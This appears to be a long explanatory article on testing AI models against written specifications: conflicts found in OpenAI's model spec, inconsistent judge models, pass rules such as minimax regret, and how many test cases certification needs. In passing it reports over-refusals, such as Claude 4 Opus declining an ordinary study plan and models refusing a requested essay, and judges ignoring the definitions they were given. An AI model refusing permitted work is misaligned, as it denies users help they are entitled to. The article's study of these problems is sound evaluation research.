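In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed, citing an exception for transforming text that the user supplies. Both passages were relevant, but the judges disagreed about which mattered more. None of the three judges was consistently the strictest, so replacing a harsh judge with a milder one would not have removed the disagreement.

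### Looking for conflicts in the text itself

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpec, a method that examines a specification's text directly instead of comparing behavior. The researchers used it to search the August 18, 2026 version of OpenAI's model spec for pairs of rules that no reply could satisfy together in some possible situation. Engineers search for the same kind of boundary conditions in conflicting goals, but the researchers kept the rules in English to preserve distinctions such as "may", "should" and "must", which translation into logic tends to lose.

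Xie and colleagues divided OpenAI's specification into 405 rules, each with a condition, a required behavior and the examples or exceptions needed to understand it. OpenAI gives each section a level of authority, and higher levels prevail over lower ones, so only conflicts within a level need attention. Checking every pair of rules would still have been expensive and mostly pointless, so they sorted the rules into 32 groups by level and by the behavior they govern, and had Claude Opus 5 examine each group five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict.

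This produced 13 candidates, and two reviewers confirmed five of them, or 38.5%. Simpler methods using the same model did worse:

| What the model received | Evidence required for each report | Conflicts reported | Conflicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| The whole document, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| The original text, one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 |
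| Extracted rules, one section at a time | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by behavior | No | 221 | 3 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by behavior (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Grouping rules by behavior brings together rules from different sections. The evidence requirement mainly removed false alarms, which usually came from overlooking an exception. The full run cost $55.62, or about $11 for each confirmed conflict, so a developer could repeat the check with every revision. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the share that VeriSpec found is unknown.

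In the clearest confirmed case, a user supplies code that contains a syntax error, asks only for explanatory comments, and wants nothing but code in the reply. One rule forbids changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change. Another requires code meant for use to run, although its wording includes "typically", which may allow exceptions. The assistant can't leave the error in place and also return code that runs.

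Some of the other cases depend on how one reads the rules. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for a program to process. Under one rule, the assistant should give the output without comment, and under another, it should point out false premises in a request. The rules conflict if the sentence is a premise of the request, but one could equally read it as just material to translate. In another case, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favor of slavery. Under a rule about creative work, the assistant should comply without imposing an objective point of view, while under another, its answers to "questions about fundamental human rights violations" should condemn them. Whether these rules conflict depends on whether a request for a monologue counts as a question.

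Another case doesn't meet the researchers' definition of a conflict. A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks for reassurance. One rule says the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness, and another tells it not to flatter. The first rule only permits politeness, so the assistant can satisfy both by not using that permission. It is still unclear whether kind words count as flattery here, but that is an ambiguity rather than a conflict. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them internally.

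### Disagreement without ambiguity

Models or judges can disagree for reasons other than the text of the specification. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) separates four possible sources of a disputed verdict: what the rules require, what the system did, how the judge assessed it, and how someone defined the categories. Only the first involves competing readings of the specification.

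Differences in behavior often come from training or from other parts of the product. Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know which version of a specification a developer used to train a given model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology, an ordinary educational request, while Claude 4 Sonnet answered. The refusal came from a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus, and rewriting a specification would not have changed that filter.

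Other differences are plain mistakes and don't show that a rule is ambiguous. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to support, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris, which broke a rule requiring political neutrality. Most of the other models took a different approach.

Models may also disagree where the specification deliberately leaves them free to choose. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some went on to suggest safer means of self-defense. The judges passed every reply. Zhang and colleagues think the specification lacks detail here because it doesn't distinguish the better replies from the worse ones. But a developer might be content to set a minimum standard and let models differ above it.

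Trade-off tests can make weak preferences look strong. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The share of responses that used one of those two answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. A forced choice would have hidden them. The problem is less severe in Zhang and colleagues' study because models could respond freely, but the scenarios still encourage models to favor one side.

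A judge model's verdict can depend on how many rules it is given. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification. In one conversation, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given the full set. Depending on the judge, using the full set led to a statistically significant change in verdicts for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always toward leniency.

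It isn't obvious which verdict is right. A judge given all the rules may have good reason to be more lenient, since lawyers also interpret provisions in light of one another, or it may have checked each rule less carefully. The effect also makes studies hard to compare, because He and colleagues gave their judges one rule at a time, while Zhang and colleagues gave theirs the whole specification.

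Liao and colleagues then changed the judge and the text separately, which is a better way to find the cause than counting disagreements. They called a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the full set differed from what its separate verdicts implied. Training one judge to make these verdicts agree reduced inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% of conversations. Rewriting the rules without changing the judge also helped. Two revised versions that stated priorities and exceptions explicitly made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent, while introducing new inconsistencies in about 4%. Both the judge and the wording therefore seem to contribute to inconsistency.

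Even when the text is the cause, a split vote can mean two different things. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each reader both whether a rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it. A reader who says that it permits the case and doesn't prohibit it scores 1, one who says the opposite scores 0, and one who can't say either scores ½. If *x̄* is the average score, disagreement is

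*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*).

If ten readers all score ½, *d* = 1, and the same is true if five score 1 and five score 0. Dong and colleagues therefore split *d* into uncertainty within each reader and differences between readers. In the first example, *d* comes entirely from uncertainty within readers, and in the second, entirely from differences between them. Response sets capture a similar distinction.

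### Agreement without clarity

A defect can also go undetected when models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Their disagreement score was low, so a search for disagreement would have missed the case. Yet Zhang and colleagues consider the refusal a violation, because the specification says that the assistant should present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. That judgment is disputable, since the specification also requires factual accuracy, but a developer would want to know about the dispute.

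Language models learn from overlapping text and go through similar safety training, so a panel of them is less independent than its size suggests. Reynolds describes an experiment by Alloula and colleagues (2026) in which judges received altered definitions of safety. Applying these definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average. They seem to have relied partly on their trained idea of what is safe. Several such judges could agree perfectly about a badly written rule because they are judging by that trained idea rather than the rule's wording.

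A single judge also fails to reveal alternative readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. It gave an unqualified yes under one prompt and an equally confident no under others. Someone who asked only once would not learn that the meaning of "landscaping" was in dispute.

Asking a model how ambiguous a text is doesn't work well either. For each of 20 rule texts on campus speech, Dong and colleagues asked 30 people, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, to apply the text to 20 cases based on real controversies. They then ranked the texts by how much people disagreed. A model's direct ratings of ambiguity matched this ranking only weakly. Simulated readers with different backgrounds, each applying the rules to specific cases, came closer, with a rank correlation of 0.48,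 where 1 would be a perfect match. This moderate result from a single subject area suggests that simulated readers can help find texts worth checking, but that a developer still needs people to check them.

Agreement among people also doesn't establish what the author meant. Every judge on a panel might adopt the current-cabin reading of the airline's rules, giving an entropy of 0, even though the airline meant permanent status. An agent that followed that reading would sell upgrades and change flights against the airline's wishes, and the panel would pass it every time.

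## What should count as passing when readings disagree?

A tester who has estimated how well an agent does under each reading still has to decide whether the agent passes. The decision is easy if the agent does well under all of them. If it does well under some and badly under others, the tester needs a rule for combining the results. Several rules seem reasonable, and they can favor different agents.

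### Agreeing on the criterion before testing

Engineers agree on acceptance criteria before testing. A usable criterion has a threshold, a method of measurement and someone responsible for the decision. "The agent should handle flight changes well" has none of these. An airline could instead require the agent to follow the rules in at least 80% of 500 scripted requests, check this in the booking records, and have the head of customer service accept or reject the result.

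According to NASA's *Creating the Validation Plan with a Validation Requirements Matrix*, engineers should choose a validation approach while they are still developing the requirements. The matrix lists each planned activity, its method, and the organization that will carry it out. Under NASA's *Product Validation*, the project fixes the stakeholders' expectations before testing starts. The final report states whether each validation passed or failed and which version of the expectations the engineers used. For a rule with several readings, that version would have to specify which reading applies.

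If a product fails a test, the engineers first check whether the test was at fault. If it wasn't, they redesign the product or negotiate with the customer over what can be done. In *Mathematical Foundations for Validation in Systems Engineering*, Kannan and SureshKumar describe validation criteria as proxies for what stakeholders need, and say that the stakeholders and the contractor agree on whether to rework or deploy the system. They complain that current practice relies on heuristics and a lot of human judgment, and has no meaningful unit for measuring how valid a system is.

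Settling the pass criterion early matters even more when readings conflict, because a developer who has already seen the results can often find a rule under which its agent passes.

### How Waymo approves a release

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because much of their software is learned from data and companies have had to decide when it is good enough for public roads. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that the robotaxi company Waymo uses to approve a new release.

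Some of the criteria concern how the car drives. One compares its predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Another compares its ability to avoid collisions that other road users start with that of a modeled attentive, unimpaired driver. A criterion called "impeded progress" covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that get stranded. Without it, a car could improve its collision record by hardly moving, much as the booking program avoided doing anything forbidden by refusing requests. Other criteria concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished the required safety analyses.

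Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation. Each method has an owner who recommends targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the targets and the release. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets.

Favarò and colleagues say that such different risks cannot currently be combined into a fully numerical total, so the committee and the board weigh the twelve results qualitatively. No criterion formally dominates the others, but some may carry more weight, and new ones often start out as background information. One failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, but a single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say that this has happened.

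Besides approving or rejecting a release, the board can limit the number of miles, leave out difficult conditions such as dense fog, or introduce the release gradually. An airline could similarly release its agent for every request except those on which the readings disagree.

Other companies have not converged on a method. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The experts combined requirements, measurements, accumulated mileage and engineering judgment, and some said that time and resources also influenced how much they tested. They reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts, but Waymo (2025) also says the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

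Regulators have also left much of what counts as passing undefined. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules require manufacturers to show that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafts of the rules relied less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, in-service monitoring and the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

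An acceptance criterion can itself have several readings. European rules compare an automated vehicle with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) raises the question of how to turn this into numbers when countries differ in what they accept as competent driving. People can therefore agree on a criterion before a test and still disagree about whether the car met it.

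Waymo's way of combining results doesn't transfer directly to competing readings, because Waymo's criteria must all be met, while competing readings are alternatives. A poor score under one reading is a problem only if that reading is right.

### Five rules applied to three policies

An invented example makes the options easier to compare. Suppose the airline still has not settled the dispute over basic economy upgrades, and its testers are considering the two earlier readings and a third:

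- **A:** The permanent-status reading, under which an upgrade unlocks nothing.
- **B:** The current-cabin reading, under which the agent may upgrade the ticket and then change the flight.
- **C:** The agent may do this if the customer asks for it, but must not suggest it.

The airline has three candidate policies. P1 never changes a flight after such an upgrade. P2 suggests the upgrade to anyone it would help. P3 refers these customers to staff. The testers give all three the same requests, most of which involve a possible upgrade. They then mark each run from 0 to 1 under each reading, with deductions for forbidden actions, wrongful refusals and referrals. These are the average marks:

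| | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** (never uses the upgrade route) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **P2** (suggests the upgrade route) | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| **P3** (refers the customer to staff) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Real scores would also have a margin of error that depends on the number of runs. Taking these as exact, and setting the pass mark at 0.80, the testers could apply five rules:

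| Rule | P1 | P2 | P3 | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under every reading | Fail | Fail | Pass | P3 |
| Pass under at least one reading | Pass | Pass | Pass | None |
| Weighted average (weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.888 | 0.688 | 0.850 | P1 |
| Weighted average (equal weights) | 0.827 | 0.780 | 0.850 | P3 |
| Share of readings passed | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | P3 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.14 | P3 |

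P3 comes first in most rows, but the numbers are invented, so this is not a reason to refer customers to staff. The example is more useful for showing what changes the outcome. For example, if the pass mark rises from 0.80 to 0.86, P3 goes from passing under every reading to passing under none. P1 still passes under two readings and P2 under one, so counting readings now ranks P3 last. The average and the regret do not change, because neither uses the pass mark.

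### Minimax regret

Regret is the shortfall of a policy, under a given reading, from the best policy available for that reading. P1 scores 0.60 under B, where P2 scores 0.99, so P1's regret under B is 0.39. The minimax regret rule finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy for which it is smallest:

| | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
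| **P2** | 0.43 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| **P3** | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this rule without endorsing it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to software that has to plan a series of actions for a user who can't state exactly what they value. A reward function **r** gives a number to each action in each situation. Regan and Boutilier represent a policy by a list **f** of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The product **r** · **f** is then the total reward that the policy can expect. Let ℛ be the set of reward functions that the user might have, and F the set of all possible policies. The definition has three steps:

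1. *R*(**f**, **r**) = max over **g** in F of (**r** · **g** − **r** · **f**). This is the regret of policy **f** if **r** is the true reward function, where **g** ranges over the alternatives.
2. *MR*(**f**, ℛ) = max over **r** in ℛ of *R*(**f**, **r**). This is the policy's worst regret over all the reward functions that might be true.
3. *MMR*(ℛ) = min over **f** in F of *MR*(**f**, ℛ). This is the smallest worst regret that any policy can achieve.

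For competing readings, each reading replaces a reward function and the test score replaces the expected reward. This use of the method is a proposal, because Regan and Boutilier were not dealing with written rules.

The rule guarantees that if a policy's worst regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function is the true one. In the example, an airline that chooses P3 scores at most 0.14 less than it would have with P1 or P2. Averaging over probable readings does not provide such a limit.

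The guarantee is weaker for AI agents than for the problems in the original work, where Regan and Boutilier compare a policy with every possible alternative. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Comparing three finished agents takes only subtraction, but "the best policy available" then means the best of those three. Without P2, the best score under B would be P3's 0.85, and P1's worst regret would be 0.25 instead of 0.39. A developer who must keep regret below 0.30 could therefore pass by not building a better competitor.

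Regret also requires the testers to mark on the same scale under every reading. Doubling all the deductions under A would raise P3's worst regret from 0.14 to 0.26, although P3 would behave the same.

Regan and Boutilier allow policies that choose at random, which can reduce the worst regret. An agent that tossed a coin between P1 and P2 for each request would have a worst regret of about 0.22, roughly half that of either policy alone. But it would treat customers with identical bookings differently, which none of the three readings requires.

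If the airline will settle the question before launch, a better way to use both policies is to prepare P1 and P2, then deploy P1 if the decision is A or C and P2 if it is B. The worst regret of the pair is zero, even though these two policies have the highest regret on their own. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach for plans such as disaster rescue, where a team learns which roads are blocked shortly before it sets out. In the paper's experiments, going from one policy to two consistently reduced regret the most, often bringing it close to zero. Each extra policy still needs its own testing and approval.

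### How the rules treat caution

P3's success depends on the deduction for referring a customer to staff. With no deduction, P3 would score 1.00 under every reading, and no other policy could beat it under any of the five rules. If the average deduction rises from 0.15 to 0.21, P3 scores 0.79 and fails under every reading. So the testers largely decide how much caution to reward when they set the deduction, before they choose a rule.

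Minimax regret allows a lot of caution here. P3 wins unless its score falls below 0.60, where its worst regret would exceed P1's. At 0.61, P3 would still win, although P1's equal-weight average is 0.83. Many of the airline's customers would then wait for staff to handle requests that P1 could have handled.

Requiring a pass under every reading is stricter. If two readings require opposite actions, this rule favors a policy that hands over the disputed cases. If the pass mark is too high for that policy, no candidate passes, as happens with all three policies at a pass mark of 0.90. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes false rejection from false acceptance. Requiring a pass under every reading tends to cause false rejections. For example, it rejects P1 even if the airline meant A.

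As a remedy, the airline could adapt Waymo's separate criterion for impeded progress and limit the share of customers that the agent may refer to staff, whichever rule it uses for the readings. It would then have to defend the limit openly instead of hiding the downside of caution in a deduction.

### The benefit of the doubt

Passing an agent that satisfies at least one reading leads to the opposite error. P2 passes even though it scores only 0.55 under A. This rule is too weak a release criterion to separate the three policies.

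Accepting any one of the readings makes more sense for marking individual runs in a benchmark. An agent that withheld the certificate from a customer in *τ²-Bench* was following a defensible reading of the rules, so it seems unfair to mark that as a mistake. But if each run is marked separately, an agent could follow one reading in half of its runs and another in the rest, and get a perfect score without satisfying either consistently. To prevent this, the tester can require the agent to satisfy the same reading in every run.

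### When good scores make up for bad ones

Suppose the airline accepts any policy with an equal-weight average of at least 0.80. P1 passes with 0.827 because its high scores under A and C make up for its 0.60 under B. Testers face a similar problem when they combine several criteria. With readings, however, only one may apply, and if that one is B, P1's scores under A and C are irrelevant.

If the weights are probabilities, P1's weighted average of 0.888 is the score the airline should expect, given what it knows. In that sense, relying on the average is reasonable. But the same reading applies to every customer, so the risk doesn't average out across them. If B is right, P1 scores 0.60 across the whole customer base until somebody notices. An airline that can correct the agent within a day may accept this risk, while one that can't reverse the agent's actions should be more careful.

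Counting the readings passed doesn't show the size of a failure. P2 fails under A with a score of 0.55, but its count would still be two out of three if that score were 0.79 or 0.

Work on self-driving cars and AI agents offers several ways to limit how far a strong result can make up for a weak one. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that an automated vehicle meet criteria for both its overall statistical performance and its performance in particular scenarios. In the framework for judging AI readiness in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a low score on one of five dimensions can be a "show-stopper" until someone corrects it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) describes a release check, built around a commercial platform, in which a serious failure caps the agent's overall score. Its report gives two readiness figures and identifies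 the finding that caused the cap. The release decision is based on the capped figure.

The airline could apply the same idea by setting a minimum score under every credible reading and then comparing the averages of the policies that meet it. Only P3 meets a minimum of 0.70. If the minimum is lowered to 0.60, P1 also qualifies, and the choice between the two depends on the weights.

Minimax regret prevents most compensation because only the worst result counts, but it can't show whether that result is harmful. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that a policy can fall short of the best possible one and still do good, so they propose comparing it with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Suppose the airline's staff would score 0.70 under each reading without the agent. Then P1 is worse than no agent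 if B is right, P2 is worse if A is right, and P3 is better under all three readings.

A score below the baseline can reflect behavior that is bad but not catastrophic, such as Marklund and colleagues' example of a robot that knocks over a vase. An average mark of 0.60 could come from many polite but wrongful refusals or from a few very expensive mistakes. If some actions would be very damaging under a credible reading, the airline needs a separate limit on how often they occur.

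### Adding a reading to the list

The result can also depend on how the testers write their list of readings. Suppose someone adds a fourth reading to A, B and C. The last four columns of this table show which policy each rule then favors:

| Added reading | Scores of P1, P2, P3 | Every reading | Equal-weight average | Share passed | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | P3 | P3 | P3 | P3 |
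| A near-copy of A | 0.98, 0.55, 0.85 | P3 | P1 | P3 | P3 |
| Any referral to staff breaks the rules | 0.90, 0.88, 0.20 | None | P1 | Three-way tie | P1 |
| Every customer must end up satisfied | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 | None | P3 | P3 | P3 |

The near-copy might differ from A only for group bookings, which never come up in the tests. It adds no information about the airline's intentions. Yet the equal-weight average now counts A twice, which raises P1 to 0.865 and puts it ahead of P3. The near-copy also raises P1's share of readings passed from two-thirds to three-quarters. It doesn't affect a rule based only on the worst case.

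Testers can prevent this by grouping readings that give the same verdict on every test and assigning one weight to the group. They will have to split the group if they add a test on which its members differ. Equal weights are hard to justify even without duplicates. For example, giving the same weight to every combination of readings of the airline's rules would mean treating each of the 15 gaps as a coin toss.

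The reading that forbids all referrals is far-fetched, because the airline's rules provide for transferring customers to a human, but adding it changes the result under every rule that had favored P3. P3's worst regret rises from 0.14 to 0.70, so minimax regret now favors P1. Lutz and colleagues rely on the fact that adding a candidate model can never lower the minimax regret, and the same holds for adding a reading. A weighted average is less affected if the testers give the far-fetched reading little weight. If A, B and C share the rest equally, P3 stays ahead as long as that weight is below about 3%.

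The demand that every customer end up satisfied is impossible to meet, since some customers want things the airline doesn't offer. Once this reading is on the list, no policy can pass under every reading. Regret handles it well because all three policies do about equally badly under it, so each has little regret there. This is the main advantage Regan and Boutilier see in regret over maximin, the rule that picks the policy with the best worst-case score. Maximin would now choose P2, because its lowest score, 0.12 under the impossible reading, is the highest of the three policies' lowest scores. P2 would win by only 0.02, despite having the largest worst-case regret.

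### Where could the weights come from?

The weight given to a reading can mean two things. If the author of the rule meant one thing, a reading's weight is the probability that it's what the author meant. If the revenue department wants A and the customer-service department wants B, the weight is each department's share in a compromise, which they have to negotiate. Evidence about what the author meant can change a probability, but it doesn't show how much influence a department should have.

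Testers could estimate how likely each reading is from earlier drafts of the rule, the reasons the author gave, and how staff have handled similar requests. Surveying readers or language models is easier, but their agreement doesn't establish what the author meant, and similar models could mostly choose the same reading, leaving almost no weight for the others.

Someone who could in principle write down their preferences in full may not know, before doing the work, which specification would express them. Marklund and colleagues call this "specification uncertainty" and represent it with a probability distribution. An airline could interpret its weights the same way, as its uncertainty about what it would decide if it took the time. This interpretation gives the weights a meaning but does not provide a way to measure them.

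It's better to keep the seriousness of a mistake out of the weights. If a wrongful flight change costs the airline more than a wrongful refusal, the testers can deduct more for it. If they raise the weight of reading A instead, nobody can tell whether they thought A was likely or violating it was expensive.

Often the testers don't need an exact weight. If B and C split the remaining weight equally, P1 has a higher average than P3 once A's weight exceeds about 0.43. People who put A's weight at 0.5 and 0.8 would therefore choose the same policy. If their estimates fall on both sides of 0.43, they can't agree on a policy by comparing averages, and it would be worth asking the airline about A before testing further.

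### Who may exclude a reading?

Under some of these rules, a single reading can decide the outcome, so whoever controls the list of readings has a lot of power. Suppose the developer of P1, which failed the strictest rule, persuades the testers to remove B as unreasonable. P1 then passes under both remaining readings, has the highest average whatever their weights, and has zero regret, which makes it the best of the three policies.

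The testers therefore need a standard for excluding readings that doesn't depend on the results. The three conditions for a reasonable interpretation in He et al. (relevance, groundedness and consistency) could be a starting point. The ban on all referrals would probably fail, because it contradicts another part of the rules. Both A and B would probably pass, so the testers could not drop either just because it is inconvenient.

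They also need to decide who applies the standard. Waymo separates recommending a target from approving it, and the team that writes its safety case is independent of those who developed or carry out the evaluations. An airline could let its developer propose exclusions, with written reasons, and have someone who isn't responsible for the agent's launch accept or reject them before any results come in. Customers have the most to lose if B is dropped from the list, and NASA's advice to consult stakeholders before departing from their agreed expectations suggests that customers or their representatives should have a say too.

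Language models could help draft the list without deciding what stays on it. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which up to four models propose acceptance criteria side by side. The proposals remain provisional until a human reviewer selects or edits them and submits a final version, and the software logs the reviewer's changes. Abbasi and colleagues do not claim that this makes the criteria more accurate, but the log would be useful if a customer later asked why the airline had ruled out a reading.

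An unlikely reading may still deserve attention if the consequences would be severe. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a court would find P2's suggestions to be illegal selling. The airline could reasonably leave this reading out of a minimax comparison, because the comparison would give it as much weight as any other. The airline should still ask a lawyer before letting customers use P2.

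## How many requirements and test cases does a validation need?

How much a pass shows also depends on the number of tests. Suppose an airline agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, and it does so in all *n* test conversations. If it actually fails to do so in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to safety tests. With a failure rate of 1%, it takes 299 clean tests to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%, and with a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

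That calculation covers one requirement. Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's model spec, and a developer also wants the model to behave well in situations no rule covers. More tests of the confirmation rule provide no evidence about the other rules. Testers therefore have to choose how many requirements to sample and how many cases to test for each.

### Drawing requirements from a population

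*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) introduced aligned-PAC learning, which treats both requirements and test cases as random samples. The question in ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory is how many example cases a system must learn from before it will probably make few errors on new cases of the same kind. Aligned-PAC learning extends this question to new requirements.

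A requirement *t* has three parts:

- **A loss, ℓ:** a score for the policy's behavior in one case, from 0 (no fault) to 1 (the worst fault).
- **A distribution of cases, D:** the situations in which the requirement matters, and how often each comes up.
- **A threshold, τ:** the highest average loss that is acceptable.

For the confirmation rule, the loss could be 1 if the agent changes a booking without a "yes" and 0 otherwise. The cases would be conversations in which a customer asks for a change, and the threshold might be 0.01. Write *r*ₜ(π) for the average loss of policy π over all the cases of requirement *t*. The policy violates the requirement if *r*ₜ(π) > τₜ. The requirements themselves come from a population T, and the quantity of interest is the probability of violating a fresh one:

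P( *r*ₜ(π) > τₜ ), with *t* drawn at random from T.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drive a little to the left or right, and a model can improve its average score by predicting these variations better while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards, which barely affect the average. If hazards have their own requirement, with separate cases and a separate threshold, better predictions on wide roads can't make up for failures to avoid them.

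### A certificate from 4,200 cases

In the paper's simplest test, the testers fix the policy, draw *n* requirements at random from the population, and run *k* fresh cases for each. They accept the policy only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement they drew.

They also choose three numbers in advance. The margin γ is how far above a threshold the true loss must be before the test has to catch it. The tolerance ε is the share of requirements that the policy may violate by more than γ. The risk δ is the highest acceptable chance of passing a policy that exceeds this tolerance. For any such policy, the chance that all *n* requirements pass is at most

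exp( −*n*ε(1 − e^(−2*k*γ²)) ).

To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

*k* = ln 2 / (2γ²) and *n* = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε, both rounded up.

Suppose the testers want to certify that the policy violates at most 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, with a 5% chance of false acceptance. Then *k* = 0.693 / 0.02, which rounds up to 35, and *n* = 2 × 2.996 / 0.05, which rounds up to 120. The test takes 120 × 35 = 4,200 cases.

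Thirty-five cases are too few to judge any one requirement reliably, but testing 120 randomly drawn requirements gives the testers enough chances to find a violation if violations are common. If the policy's true loss on a requirement is 0.1 above the threshold, the test may miss the violation almost half the time. If more than 5% of requirements have violations of that size, each draw has at least a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of exposing one, so the chance that all 120 draws miss is below 5%.

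Running more cases can't replace drawing more requirements. Even if the testers knew the policy's exact loss on every requirement they drew, they would still need 59 requirements, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05. Reducing the margin for certified violations from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of cases to 3,466 per requirement, or 415,920 in all.

### Good policies can fail too

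The certificate limits false acceptance but not false rejection. Suppose each requirement allows failures in up to 10% of cases. This table shows how often a policy would pass if its true failure rate were 2% or 5% on every requirement. Each row gives the same protection against false acceptance.

| Cases per requirement | Requirements | Total cases | Passes if it fails 2% of cases | Passes if it fails 5% of cases |
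|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 120 | 4,200 | 54% | Less than 0.001% |
| 100 | 70 | 7,000 | More than 99% | 45% |
| 200 | 62 | 12,400 | More than 99% | 93% |

A policy that fails half as often as allowed would almost never pass the smallest version, which has only 35 cases per requirement. Four failures are enough to fail a requirement, and across 120 requirements this is almost certain to happen at least once. A developer who expects the policy to be comfortably but not hugely better than the thresholds should therefore use more cases.

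The 5% is the chance that a bad policy passes, so a pass doesn't mean that the policy is 95% likely to be good. If nearly all the policies a developer submits are bad, most of those that pass may be bad as well.

### Measuring the gap costs more

A policy may do worse on fresh requirements than on those it trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the difference the misalignment gap. They score each requirement by its squared violation, which is 0 if the policy is within the threshold and (*r*ₜ − τₜ)² if it is above. The gap is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements.

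Their simplest estimator tests *N* = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² requirements from each group, with 1/ε cases for each requirement, where ε is the allowed error in the estimate. With ε and δ both at 0.05, it needs 14,023 fresh requirements, as many draws from the training requirements, and 560,920 cases in total. These figures aren't directly comparable with 4,200, because squaring shrinks the numbers. If the policy violated every fresh requirement by 0.2 and no training requirement, the gap would be 0.04, less than the allowed error.

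Small samples also bias the violation score upward, and adding requirements can't remove this bias. If the policy's true loss is exactly at the threshold, its true violation is zero. But in a small sample, the measured loss is sometimes above the threshold by chance, which raises the score, and measurements below the threshold don't offset this because they count as zero.

A second estimator handles this with fewer test cases. It tests many requirements on a single case each, then uses smaller groups of requirements to estimate how the average score changes as the number of cases per requirement doubles to two, four, eight and so on. These changes vary less with each doubling, so fewer requirements are needed to estimate them. Halving the error takes about four times as many cases, compared with eight times for the simple estimator.

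Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in general. In the worst case, the number of cases must grow in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε², and so must the number of fresh requirements, even if the policy's exact loss on each requirement is known. For the same reason, an opinion poll needs a large sample to tell a 50% share from a 53% share, however carefully the pollster interviews each person. The certificate needs fewer samples because it only has to detect that violations are common, and the testers reject the policy at the first sign of a violation.

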